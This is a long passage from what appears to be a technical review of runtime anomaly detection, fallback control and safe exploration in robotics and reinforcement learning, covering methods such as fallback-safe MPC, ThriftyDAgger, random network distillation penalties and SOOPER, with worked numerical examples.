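An anomaly score has no built-in connection to these sets. A lander at 12 metres may look normal if the training log contains many crashes, and a harmless drift at 200 metres may look very unusual. Designers therefore have to check separately that alarms come early enough for the fallback to work. The robot arm that dropped boxes, for example, needed between 10 and 20 steps of warning on average.

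### A robot that drove faster in familiar places

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used handover to let a robot drive faster. A neural network helped the robot navigate from camera images, and an autoencoder checked whether the images were novel. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. In novel ones, it reverted to safe behaviour that did not rely on the network.

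A false alarm in this system only slows the robot down. If the robot finds half of its route familiar and drives the other half at the baseline speed, it still completes the trip 20% faster on average. A missed alarm is more serious, because the robot then drives fast on predictions that may be wrong. Richter and Roy's claim that the method can be deployed in any environment, without concern for whether the training was appropriate, holds only if the autoencoder detects every unfamiliar scene, which autoencoders don't always do. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, adds that the robot can start with no training and widen the range of familiar environments as it gains experience.

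### Keeping a recovery plan available

A fallback that is usually safe may be unsafe from the robot's current position. A delivery drone that loses its vision can usually land safely, but not above a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) solve this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by restricting what the robot does before any alarm, so that a safe fallback always exists.

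*Fallback-safe MPC* extends *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller uses a model of the physics to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Fallback-safe MPC makes two plans at every step. The normal plan pursues the task using a neural network that interprets camera images. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable if the network fails, such as a drone's speed and tilt. It must end in a *recovery set*, a region where the robot can stay safe indefinitely without vision, such as the ground beside the road.

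The two plans must begin with the same action, so the robot can take that action without committing to either plan. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot continues with the fallback plan it has already computed. Otherwise, it makes two new plans. The controller rejects any action that would leave the robot without a fallback, even if that action is best for the task.

In a simulated road crossing, the drone first kept a landing site available on the near side. It slowed down and switched to a site on the far side only once it had found a plan to reach it. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and it crash-landed on the road. These simulations gave the drone a perfect failure detector, so they tested only the planning.

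The detector needs its own calibration. The designers set the largest error in the network's position estimate that the normal plan can tolerate. They then record trial runs in which they know the true position, and note the anomaly score at the first step where the error exceeds that limit. With 99 such faults and a chosen miss rate δ of 10%, the alarm threshold is roughly the tenth-lowest recorded score. This method limits missed faults, so it needs examples of faults, unlike conformal calibration on normal flights, which limits false alarms.

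If *n* is the number of recorded faults, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{no safety limit broken during the run}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1} - \text{TV}$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the faults in real use differ statistically from the recorded ones. Designers usually can't measure it. With 99 recorded faults, δ = 0.1 and TV = 0, the robot stays within its limits in at least 89% of runs. If changed conditions raise TV to 0.3, the guarantee drops to 59%.

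The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, because a poor detector only raises more false alarms. But it assumes that the model of the physics is correct, disturbances such as wind stay within known bounds, the backup measurements are always accurate and a fallback exists at the start. Promising a low risk also requires many recorded faults. If the designers wanted a total risk of 1% and had recorded 99 faults or fewer, the alarm would sound at every step.

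Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. The detector used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its anomaly score, and the fallback was to brake. They calibrated the detector on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With the total risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would have failed without it.

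The results in the taxiing test were much better than the detectors' results with the robot arm, but the taxiing test was easier in one respect, because the calibration runs contained the same mixture of weather as the test runs. Up to 20% of the stops were unnecessary, because an error in the position estimate doesn't always take an aircraft off the runway.

### Later systems

Fallback-safe MPC never returns control after an alarm, so a brief rain shower that sets off an alarm ends the trip. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) can resume normal driving. It checks a recovery manoeuvre before starting it, monitors the manoeuvre while it is under way, and then considers normal driving plans again. If no plan passes the check, the car brakes as a last resort, and braking doesn't have to pass the same check.

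Other researchers train a network to estimate whether recovery is still possible. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a walking robot switches to a balancing policy if the network predicts that it can't recover or if the prediction is very uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes, and it reduced failures at every level of disturbance. Under the hardest pushes, a confident prediction of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. The researchers suggest using this time to limit the damage from the fall.

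*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that avoids a full handover. The agent estimates changes in properties such as friction from its recent transitions. It proposes several actions, predicts where each one leads and discards those that come too close to danger, leaving a margin for prediction error. In simulated tasks with unfamiliar physics, it broke safety limits less often than the methods it was compared with. Unlike an anomaly detector, the shield needs a definition of danger, but it lets the policy keep working after a harmless change.

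### When to call a person

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let a robot call a person for either of two reasons. The robot learns by imitating demonstrations and continues to learn from the person's interventions. Its novelty score comes from *B* copies of its policy, trained on different samples of the human data. If each copy proposes an action with *m* components, the score is the variance of each component across the copies, averaged over the components:

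$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{Var}_{b}\big[\pi_b(s)_j\big]$$

The other score estimates the chance that the robot will fail at its task:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Here *Q̂* is a learned estimate of the discounted probability of reaching the goal. "Risk" in this formula does not measure the severity of a failure, and it increases with distance from the goal because of the discounting. With γ = 0.99, a robot with a 90% chance of reaching a goal 20 steps away has a risk score of 0.26. If the goal is 100 steps away, the same 90% chance gives a score of 0.67.

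The second score, which estimates the chance of failure, covers situations that are familiar but require precision. Hoque and colleagues' example is moving a fork close to a person's mouth, which can go wrong even if it appears in every demonstration. The novelty score is still needed because the estimate of failure is unreliable far from its training data. The robot asks for help if either score is too high. FIPER, by contrast, raises an alarm only when two scores are high together, which reduces false alarms but misses failures that raise only one score.

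The designers set the thresholds by choosing how often the robot may make a request. With a limit of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores in states the robot has already visited. The limit applies to each score separately, so the total can be almost twice as high. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and the risk of failure on 0.79%.

In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. The researchers tested each trained policy alone and then with a person available.

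| Who or what triggers an intervention | Human actions per successful training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk of failure | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk of failure only | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| The person decides | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Adding the risk score to the novelty score raised success without human help from 49% to 73%. But it also gave the robot more than five times as many human actions per successful episode to learn from, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. With help available, success rose only from 18 to 20 out of 20, and a difference that large would arise by chance about half the time. Leaving out novelty instead of risk lowered success in that test to 12 out of 20. On a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger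 succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help.

### Anomaly scores against simpler triggers

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested help-seeking in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. Its benchmark, *YRC-Bench* (Yield and Request Control), tests an agent on unfamiliar tasks after it has mastered its training tasks. At each step, the agent can act by itself or let a simulated expert act. The benchmark deducts a fraction α of the average reward per step each time the expert acts, and combines results over several values of α.

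The anomaly detector in the comparison was *Deep SVDD*, a network that maps training states into a small sphere and scores a new state by its distance from the centre. The simpler triggers used only the agent's confidence in its own action. One of them, the *margin*, is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. The agent asks for help if these are 48% and 45%, a margin of 0.03, but carries on if they are 90% and 5%, a margin of 0.85.

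No expert was available during training, so the researchers chose the thresholds by training a deliberately weak agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as its expert.

The confidence-based triggers did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, but no method came first in more than three. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more elaborate methods in several environments, much as random stops had prevented more drops than PEDM in the heavy-box test. Danesh and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that complex anomaly detection is the best choice.

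This evidence against one detector doesn't cover detectors that compare predictions with what happens next, such as PEDM. The benchmark also measures reward minus a penalty for asking for help, so a trigger that prevented a rare, severe accident might get little credit. But no trigger in the comparison came close to the best possible result in every environment. In 10 of them, a switching policy trained directly on the test tasks, with access to the expert, did substantially better. A threshold on one score may be too crude a rule for deciding when to ask for help.

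### Constant switching

A single threshold can make control switch too often between the policy and the fallback controller. If the threshold is 3 and the scores run 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 and 3.2, control switches at every step. This can be dangerous even if each controller is safe on its own. For example, if the policy steers left around a rock and the fallback steers right, a robot that alternates between them may drive straight into the rock.

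The usual remedy for rapid switching is *hysteresis*, which uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. The fallback might take over when the anomaly score rises above 3 and hand back control only when it falls below 2. ThriftyDAgger asks for help when the robot's estimated risk of failure is above the 99th percentile, but returns control only when that risk is below the median and the robot's proposed action is close to the person's.

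Hysteresis doesn't prevent slower loops between the policy and the fallback. A fallback may bring a robot back to a familiar corridor, where the policy resumes and heads for the same unfamiliar doorway. Designers can limit how many times the policy regains control or, as in fallback-safe MPC, never let it resume. The method in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* chooses between the policy and the fallback at every step and still guarantees that the system reaches its goal. This guarantee requires a fallback that could reach the goal alone, so it doesn't apply to one that just stops the system.

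### Overloaded operators

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a person as

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where *C* is the number of interventions, *L* the time lost in switching attention and *I* the average number of actions per intervention. They asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, ask for help when they expect the robot's action to differ from the person's. LazyDAgger also has hysteresis.

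| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

LazyDAgger needed fewer than half as many interventions as SafeDAgger but almost as many human actions. If each switch of control counts as ten actions, the total burden is about 455 actions for SafeDAgger, 320 for LazyDAgger and 258 for ThriftyDAgger. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger. Each session lasted only 350 time steps, which is too short to test how well people respond after hours of alarms.

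Alarms can also come all at once, even when a system limits the average number of interventions. If each of ten robots needs help for three minutes an hour, one person helping them all is busy half the time. But if a storm makes all ten robots' camera images unfamiliar at the same moment, the last robot waits 27 minutes for help.

### Late alarms

Waiting for stronger evidence reduces false alarms but uses up time that the fallback needs. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested a detector on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle. The detector collects a dynamics model's prediction errors over *T* steps and tests whether their average differs from zero:

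$$\tau = \frac{\bar{D}}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{T}}$$

where *D̄* is the average error and σ̂ its standard deviation per step. To reach the usual significance level of 5%, τ has to be about 2. If a fault shifts the average error by 0.28 standard deviations, this takes about 50 steps. A shift half as large takes about 200.

The researchers made the car accelerate 10% harder in one test and added heavy rain at sunset in another. Both changes sometimes caused collisions. The detector's AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.93, but the results became significant only after more than five seconds (50 steps of 0.1 seconds). A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 70 metres in five seconds. The delay matters less for the altered engine, which the detector could identify early in a trip, than for rain that starts just before an obstacle appears.

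Designers can respond to weak evidence with a mild fallback and save a drastic one for strong evidence. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but only 3 metres from 25. If it slows down at the first sign of an anomaly, it covers less ground while the evidence accumulates, and a later alarm can still come in time for it to stop.

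## Deciding what is anomalous while the agent explores

Most handover schemes protect a policy that has finished learning, so their designers can keep the reference data fixed. An agent that is still learning improves by trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know, and those actions lead it into states that an anomaly detector flags. A lander that handed over control at every unfamiliar tilt during training would never learn to recover from one.

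### One score used in both directions

Researchers have used the same number to draw agents towards unfamiliar states and to keep them away. The number is the error in random network distillation (RND), which measures how badly a trained network copies a fixed random one. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), it serves as a *novelty bonus*, extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers in offline learning, where the agent has only recorded data, subtract it instead. If η is the score and β its weight, the two agents maximise

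$$r_t + \beta \eta_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_t - \beta \eta_t$$

Suppose a robot can patrol a corridor, which earns 1 point per step and has an anomaly score of 0.1, or enter a new room, which earns nothing and has a score of 2. With β = 1, the first agent adds the score to the reward, so it values the corridor at 1.1 and the room at 2, and enters the room. The second agent subtracts the score, so it values the corridor at 0.9 and the room at −2, and stays in the corridor. The score measures the room's unfamiliarity equally accurately in both cases, and the designers decide whether the agent should seek or avoid unfamiliar places.

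Turning the RND bonus into a penalty took more than reversing its sign. Earlier work had concluded that RND could not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough to serve as a penalty. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) found that the score did separate them, but training could not steer the policy to the low-scoring actions because of how the random network combined the state with the action. They changed the network so that one input sets a multiplier and an offset for the features computed from the other, a technique called feature-wise linear modulation. With this change, a single RND penalty performed about as well as methods that train ensembles of networks, and far better than other methods without ensembles. A score used as a penalty, unlike one used only for detection, must therefore fall steadily enough toward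 familiar actions for training to follow it there.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) names both uses in its title. Designers therefore have precedent for using a score from exploration research in a safety monitor, but the monitor will also have that score's faults.

### Noise that never becomes familiar

The best-known fault of novelty bonuses is the *noisy TV problem*. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes it as a thought experiment in which an agent finds a screen that shows an endless series of unique images. Each image triggers the bonus, so the agent has no reason to leave.

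RND can handle unpredictable inputs if the same ones recur, as they would if the screen showed the six faces of a die in random order. It can't learn unique images by repetition. In the robot example, the score of the new room might fall from 2 to 0.1 after enough visits, while the score beside the screen stays at 2. The exploring agent then settles in front of the screen, where it gets 2 points per step, compared with 1.1 in the corridor.

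The same noise repels an agent that is penalized for novelty. Suppose a charging point beside the screen is worth 1.5 points per step. A 2-point penalty reduces that to −0.5, so the robot won't use it no matter how many safe visits the data contain. Leaves moving in the wind or reflections on a wet road could have the same effect on a real robot. The damage may be smaller if the penalty is used only to compare actions in the same recorded state, since the noise then raises every action's novelty score by a similar amount.

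*Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* replaces the random network with the agent's own value function. Its bonus comes from the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value the agent expected and the reward plus its estimate of the next state's value. Images that don't affect the return should stop producing a bonus once the agent has learned that they are irrelevant. This change is sensible for exploration but doubtful for safety, because hazards that the reward leaves out would stop producing a signal too.

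### Frozen and updated detectors

Designers who use a novelty penalty during learning have to decide whether new experience should enter the reference data. For example, a delivery robot might have reference data that contain no bridges. It finds a dry bridge and an icy one, and crossing either saves it 2 points per trip. It never falls on the dry bridge but falls on 1% of its crossings of the icy one. The reward doesn't include the damage from a fall.

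The reference data of a *frozen* detector never change, so the penalty for each bridge stays at, say, 10. With an *updated* detector, every crossing makes the bridge more familiar. Count-based exploration methods commonly use a bonus proportional to 1/√*n* after *n* visits, and a penalty that follows the same rule would be 10/√*n*.

| Crossings so far | Frozen penalty, either bridge | Updated penalty, either bridge | Chance of a fall on the next icy crossing | Chance of at least one fall on the icy bridge so far |
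|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 10 | 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | Almost 100% |

The frozen detector keeps the robot off both the icy bridge and the dry one, which loses it 2 points on every trip. The updated detector stops deterring the robot from either bridge if random exploratory moves take it across each one 25 times, because the penalty then falls to 2 points and no longer outweighs the 2 points saved by crossing. After 100 crossings the penalty is a tenth of its original size, though the ice is as slippery as before. Neither detector distinguishes the two bridges, because both detectors score familiarity and the bridges are always equally familiar.

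The updated detector measures novelty correctly. The factor 1/√*n* is also the rate at which the standard error of an average shrinks, so it tracks how much the robot still has to learn about the bridge. If the robot records its falls, its estimate of the risk of falling can take over as the penalty fades. Otherwise, nothing protects the robot once the penalty has faded.

For continuous states, a network has to replace the count, and designers may not know how fast its score will fall. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target network's output from a normal distribution, which makes the bonus more consistent and makes it possible to analyse how the bonus converges. The analysis treats the distributions for different states as independent, although similar states probably have similar distributions. If the decline were predictable, the protection from a safety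 penalty would still expire, but its designer would have a better idea of when.

Freezing the detector, as AnoSeqs does, makes most sense when the designers have a safe source of varied experience, such as a simulator. The simulator has to contain every kind of safe situation the agent will need. If it has no wet roads, the agent receives a penalty whenever it rains, even when it drives well. A frozen detector also can't detect that a familiar place has become more dangerous unless the change shows up in its inputs.

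### Admitting states after a safe outcome

Designers can let the reference data grow while controlling what enters. An early method of this kind is PI-SRL, which García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tested on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated business. It starts from a baseline controller that is safe but performs poorly. The agent imitates the baseline and stores its experience as *cases*, each with a state, an action and an estimated value. A new state *s* is *known* if it lies within a distance θ of some stored state, and the risk function is

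$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent then adds small random changes to its actions to look for better behaviour. If they carry it into an unknown state, the baseline takes over and brings it back. The designers choose how much danger to accept by setting the size of these changes. Without any, the helicopter never crashes or improves. Larger changes let it discover more but make damage more likely. As it explores, the agent adjusts the boundary between known and unknown states to include better behaviour, and it can drop old cases that proved ineffective.

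García and Fernández contrast this risk function with an earlier definition, the probability that a policy starting in state *s* ends in an *error state*, where the episode stops with damage. Their function measures novelty rather than the probability of damage. Two assumptions connect the definitions: every error state lies in the unknown region, and the agent's learned policy never leaves the known region when it starts from a known state. The unknown region may also contain many harmless states, which are likewise assigned a risk of 1.

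The first assumption can fail as the known region grows. Suppose a robot has safely visited positions at 0, 1 and 2 metres along a path, and θ is 0.5 metres, so everything up to 2.5 metres is known. A cliff edge lies at 4 metres.

| New position visited safely | Known region now extends to |
|---|---|
| 2.6 m | 3.1 m |
| 3.2 m | 3.7 m |
| 3.8 m | 4.3 m |

After three safe visits, the rule assigns zero risk to a stretch of empty air. A smaller θ would reduce the overshoot but would also leave more of the ground unknown, so the baseline would interrupt the agent more often. The baseline also has to be safe in states it seldom entered during its demonstrations, because it takes over in those states.

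A robot can avoid stepping over the edge if it can measure how close it is to danger. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, assume a *safety function* *q*(*x*), which is unknown at first, and a threshold *q*<sub>T</sub> above which a state is unsafe. For a rover, *q* might be the slope of the ground. They also assume that *q* can't change faster than a known rate *L*:

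$$|q(x) - q(z)| \le L \, d(x, z)$$

If the threshold is 1, *L* is 0.5 per metre and the rover measures *q* = 0.2, then every point within (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 metres is safe. Where it measures 0.9, only points within 0.2 metres are known to be safe. The safe distance shrinks as *q* approaches the threshold, whereas García and Fernández's θ is the same everywhere.

Shinde and colleagues also require that the robot be able to reach a safe state without passing through unsafe ones, and then get back to where it started. This rules out a sandy hollow that is safe in itself but that the rover could not drive out of. Their robot models the safety function with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point, and uses the uncertainty to decide where to measure next.

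The rover avoids unfamiliar ground until measurements show it to be safe, and it avoids steep ground however often it passes nearby, so novelty no longer serves as a proxy for danger. The designers need a quantity that gives warning before harm occurs, a limit on how abruptly that quantity changes, known probabilities for the robot's movements, and a safe starting region. Slope can meet these conditions, but the danger of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van does not, because it can't be measured from the next street.

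### Following a moving window

The detector may need updating even if the environment stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector scores features from inside the policy's network, and training changes that network. The same video game frame can therefore produce different features after a few hundred training updates, and a detector fitted to the old features will score the new ones as anomalous.

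For use during training, Zhang and colleagues fit the detector to a moving window of recent data. For each action, the window holds *m* batches of state–action pairs. Every update adds a new batch, drops the oldest and recomputes the mean and covariance. The first half of the run contains no anomalies, so the detector is first fitted to clean data. After that, the algorithm discards any trajectory in which half the states look anomalous, so the policy doesn't learn from it.

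To limit mistakes, the algorithm fits a second detector to the states that the first has rejected. It accepts a state if the first detector classifies it as normal and the second classifies it as unlike the rejected states. It rejects a state if the first classifies it as anomalous and the second classifies it as similar to the rejected states. When the two detectors conflict, it chooses at random. In tests on *Breakout*, the pair was more accurate than a single ordinary Mahalanobis detector.

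Zhang and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games, running eight copies of the game in parallel and corrupting four of them with random noise, adversarial noise or frames from another game. Discarding the flagged trajectories reduced the loss of reward. The robust Mahalanobis distance had often performed best when the policy was frozen, but it was not consistently better during training. In some conditions, neither it nor the non-robust version did better than a distance that standardises each feature and ignores correlations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that covariances are hard to estimate well during training.

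The experiments measured reward and detection accuracy but did not measure harm separately. They also used anomalies that an agent should ignore. But an agent that reached a new level of its game while exploring would also encounter unfamiliar frames, and discarding those would remove what it most needs to learn.

A detector with a moving window can also miss a hazard that develops slowly. Suppose the window holds five batches of a lander's tilt readings, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians within each batch, and a failing engine raises the average tilt by 0.02 radians from one batch to the next. The newest batch is on average 0.06 radians above the window's mean, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which is well below a threshold of 3. After 50 batches, the lander tilts a full radian more than it did at the start. A frozen detector would give this tilt a score of 10, but the moving one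 has raised few more alarms than it would have with a healthy engine.

A detector whose window includes only data it has accepted may keep flagging a harmless change that happens suddenly. If someone repaints the landing area and the detector rejects most of the new images, few of them enter the window, so the new colour remains anomalous. Such a detector adapts more readily to gradual changes than to abrupt ones, whether or not the changes are dangerous.

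### Changes in the rules

An agent can enter a new part of a familiar world, or the world itself can change. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a detector should respond to the second. They use a *block contextual Markov decision process*, in which a hidden context *c* sets both the physics and the states the agent can observe. The context can change in the middle of an episode, as when rain begins during a drive. The designers divide contexts into normal and anomalous, and the detector's task is to find a density *p* such that

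$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for every normal } c \text{ and anomalous } c'$$

This definition removes part of the conflict with exploration. A lander that visits the lower left corner of the screen for the first time, under the gravity it trained with, is in an unfamiliar state but a familiar context, so the detector should not raise an alarm. It should raise one if gravity changes, even when the lander is in the middle of the screen.

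The agent has to infer the context from what happens to it, and in places it has never visited, it is hard to tell a change in the world from a gap in its own knowledge. Suppose the lander drifts to the right on its first visit to the corner. A wind may have started, which is a change of context, or that corner may always have been windy, in which case the agent is just learning about it. The lander could fly back to the middle to see whether it drifts there too, but this takes time, the wind may have stopped by then, and a lander in trouble may be unable to return.

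A familiar context can also be dangerous. For example, a cliff may have been in the environment all along, and falling off it involves no unusual physics. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous. In their formalism, what counts as dangerous depends on the designers' notion of safety.

Müller and colleagues also describe a *generalization-detection dilemma*. To help an agent cope with new surroundings, researchers often train it to ignore whatever doesn't affect its task. A car trained to drive from one town to another might learn to ignore the landscape, including the smoke from a forest fire. An agent that adapts to every new situation has a similar problem, because each situation becomes normal to it. They want an agent that can handle new conditions and a detector that still reports them. An agent that learns throughout its life could also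 use the anomaly score to decide whether to keep adapting or leave its policy unchanged.

They criticize the tests usually used to evaluate detectors. One study they discuss matches Zhang and colleagues' design, with added noise and frames from other games, and they regard such tests as ordinary pattern recognition in which reinforcement learning only supplies the images. They want tests with anomalies that arise within the environment and change over time, such as occasional road workers. For detection after training, they suggest reusing novelty scores from exploration research, including RND, though they note that these scores reflect only the consequences of short-term decisions.

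### Counting uncertainty as a cost and as a bonus

Designers who have a cost signal and a safe policy to start from don't need to use novelty as a proxy for danger. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that keeps the expected total cost of an episode within a budget *d* while exploring. The safe policy, or *prior policy*, performs poorly but incurs little cost, and it might come from a simulator or recorded data.

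SOOPER learns an ensemble of dynamics models and uses their disagreement σ as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. At each step, the agent proposes an action and estimates what it would cost to take that action and then let the prior policy finish the episode. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

$$Q_c(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c_k + \lambda \sigma_k\big)\right]$$

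Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is the cost *k* steps ahead and λ the weight on uncertainty. If *C<sub>t</sub>* is the discounted cost so far, the agent may take the action only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Otherwise the prior policy takes over. This handover rule is like those that follow an alarm, but it is triggered by the potential cost. Novelty matters only to the extent that it makes that cost uncertain.

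The two bridges show the difference. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10, has already incurred a cost of 3, and ignores discounting. The table gives invented estimates from before and after the robot has gathered data nearby.

| Bridge and stage | Estimated cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total with cost so far | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, early | 2 | 6 | 11 | Prior policy |
| Dry, later | 2 | 0.6 | 5.6 | Learning policy |
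| Icy, early | 2 | 6 | 11 | Prior policy |
| Icy, later | 7.5 | 0.6 | 11.1 | Prior policy |

The penalty for uncertainty falls to a tenth in both cases, just as the updated penalty did. The robot may now cross the dry bridge but not the icy one, because an estimate of the cost has replaced the uncertainty penalty. It has to learn this estimate from permitted driving on similar surfaces, without crossing either bridge. If it can't learn anything about bridges from that driving, it won't be allowed to cross either one.

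SOOPER also uses this uncertainty to encourage exploration. It trains the learning policy inside its dynamics model, where mistakes do no damage, and adds a multiple of σ to the reward. Uncertainty therefore counts in favour of an action when the agent plans and against it when the agent checks the budget. Because these two uses are separate, SOOPER does not have to balance exploration and caution through a single penalty.

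In SOOPER's planning model, an episode ends wherever the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can do better. For example, if the prior policy would earn 4 more points and the agent can find a permitted route that earns 8, it will learn that route. MOReL also ends its planned episodes at the edge of the known region, but with an endless penalty.

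### What the guarantee covers

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. They also bound the *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over *N* episodes compared with the best policy that respects the budget:

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2} \sqrt{N}\right)$$

Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics, and it may grow with the amount of data. If Γ stayed constant, the average loss per episode would shrink like 1/√*N*, so it would be ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100. The bound guarantees that the average loss vanishes only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of *N*, so it is informative only for fairly smooth dynamics. Earlier guarantees often covered only the final policy, so an agent could perform arbitrarily badly while learning it.

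The safety guarantee, like a limit on the average anomaly score, allows some bad episodes. If a crash counts as 1 against a budget of 0.01, the robot may crash about once in 100 episodes, ignoring discounting. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states to future work. The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth to a known degree, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct, and that the prior policy meets the budget under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. In practice, an ensemble of neural networks estimates the uncertainty, and the networks can all make the same mistake.

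The experiments support the method within those limits. In five simulated tasks, the prior policy was trained with altered physics, and the agent then learned under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within its cost limits throughout training on all five. On each task, no other method that stayed within the limits clearly outperformed it. SOOPER also worked with camera images in a pole-swinging task and with a prior policy trained on two million recorded transitions.

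A small remote-controlled race car then learned on a real track, where it had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward and met the cost constraint throughout learning. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, though mistakes matter less when the car can start again after each attempt.

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) has the more modest aim of reducing the total cost over the whole of training. Its agent has a cost signal but no safe policy, so it begins with random behaviour and will do some harm. Before each update, the method shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes performance worse, calculates an improvement from there, and applies it to the original policy. In a simplified analysis, this gives more weight to rare unsafe actions and less to rare safe ones. Mani and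 colleagues report fewer failures and better task performance than existing methods on several simulated control tasks, but they offer no guarantee for any single episode.

### Traps for a thorough explorer

Some mistakes can't be undone. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves what this implies for an agent that explores everything. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment a computer could simulate, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would be better.

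For that guarantee to hold, the agent can never permanently rule out an action, because however bad the action has looked, some possible environment fits all the evidence so far and rewards it from now on. The agent therefore has to keep trying everything, including actions that might destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

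The theorem covers any event, including destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means the agent stops having recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues regard the second outcome as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world, because an agent that can no longer damage itself by any means must have lost many ordinary abilities. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

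Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that an agent can always get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers working on safe exploration. Although an algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is different, one designed for reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake is permanent.

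The result explains why designers must still choose between frozen and updated detectors, even with better scores. If a novelty penalty fades completely, an agent that explores enough will eventually try the dangerous actions, but a permanent penalty may keep the agent from finding something better. SOOPER doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees near-optimal performance only in smooth environments where the agent starts with a safe policy and the environment resets after each episode.

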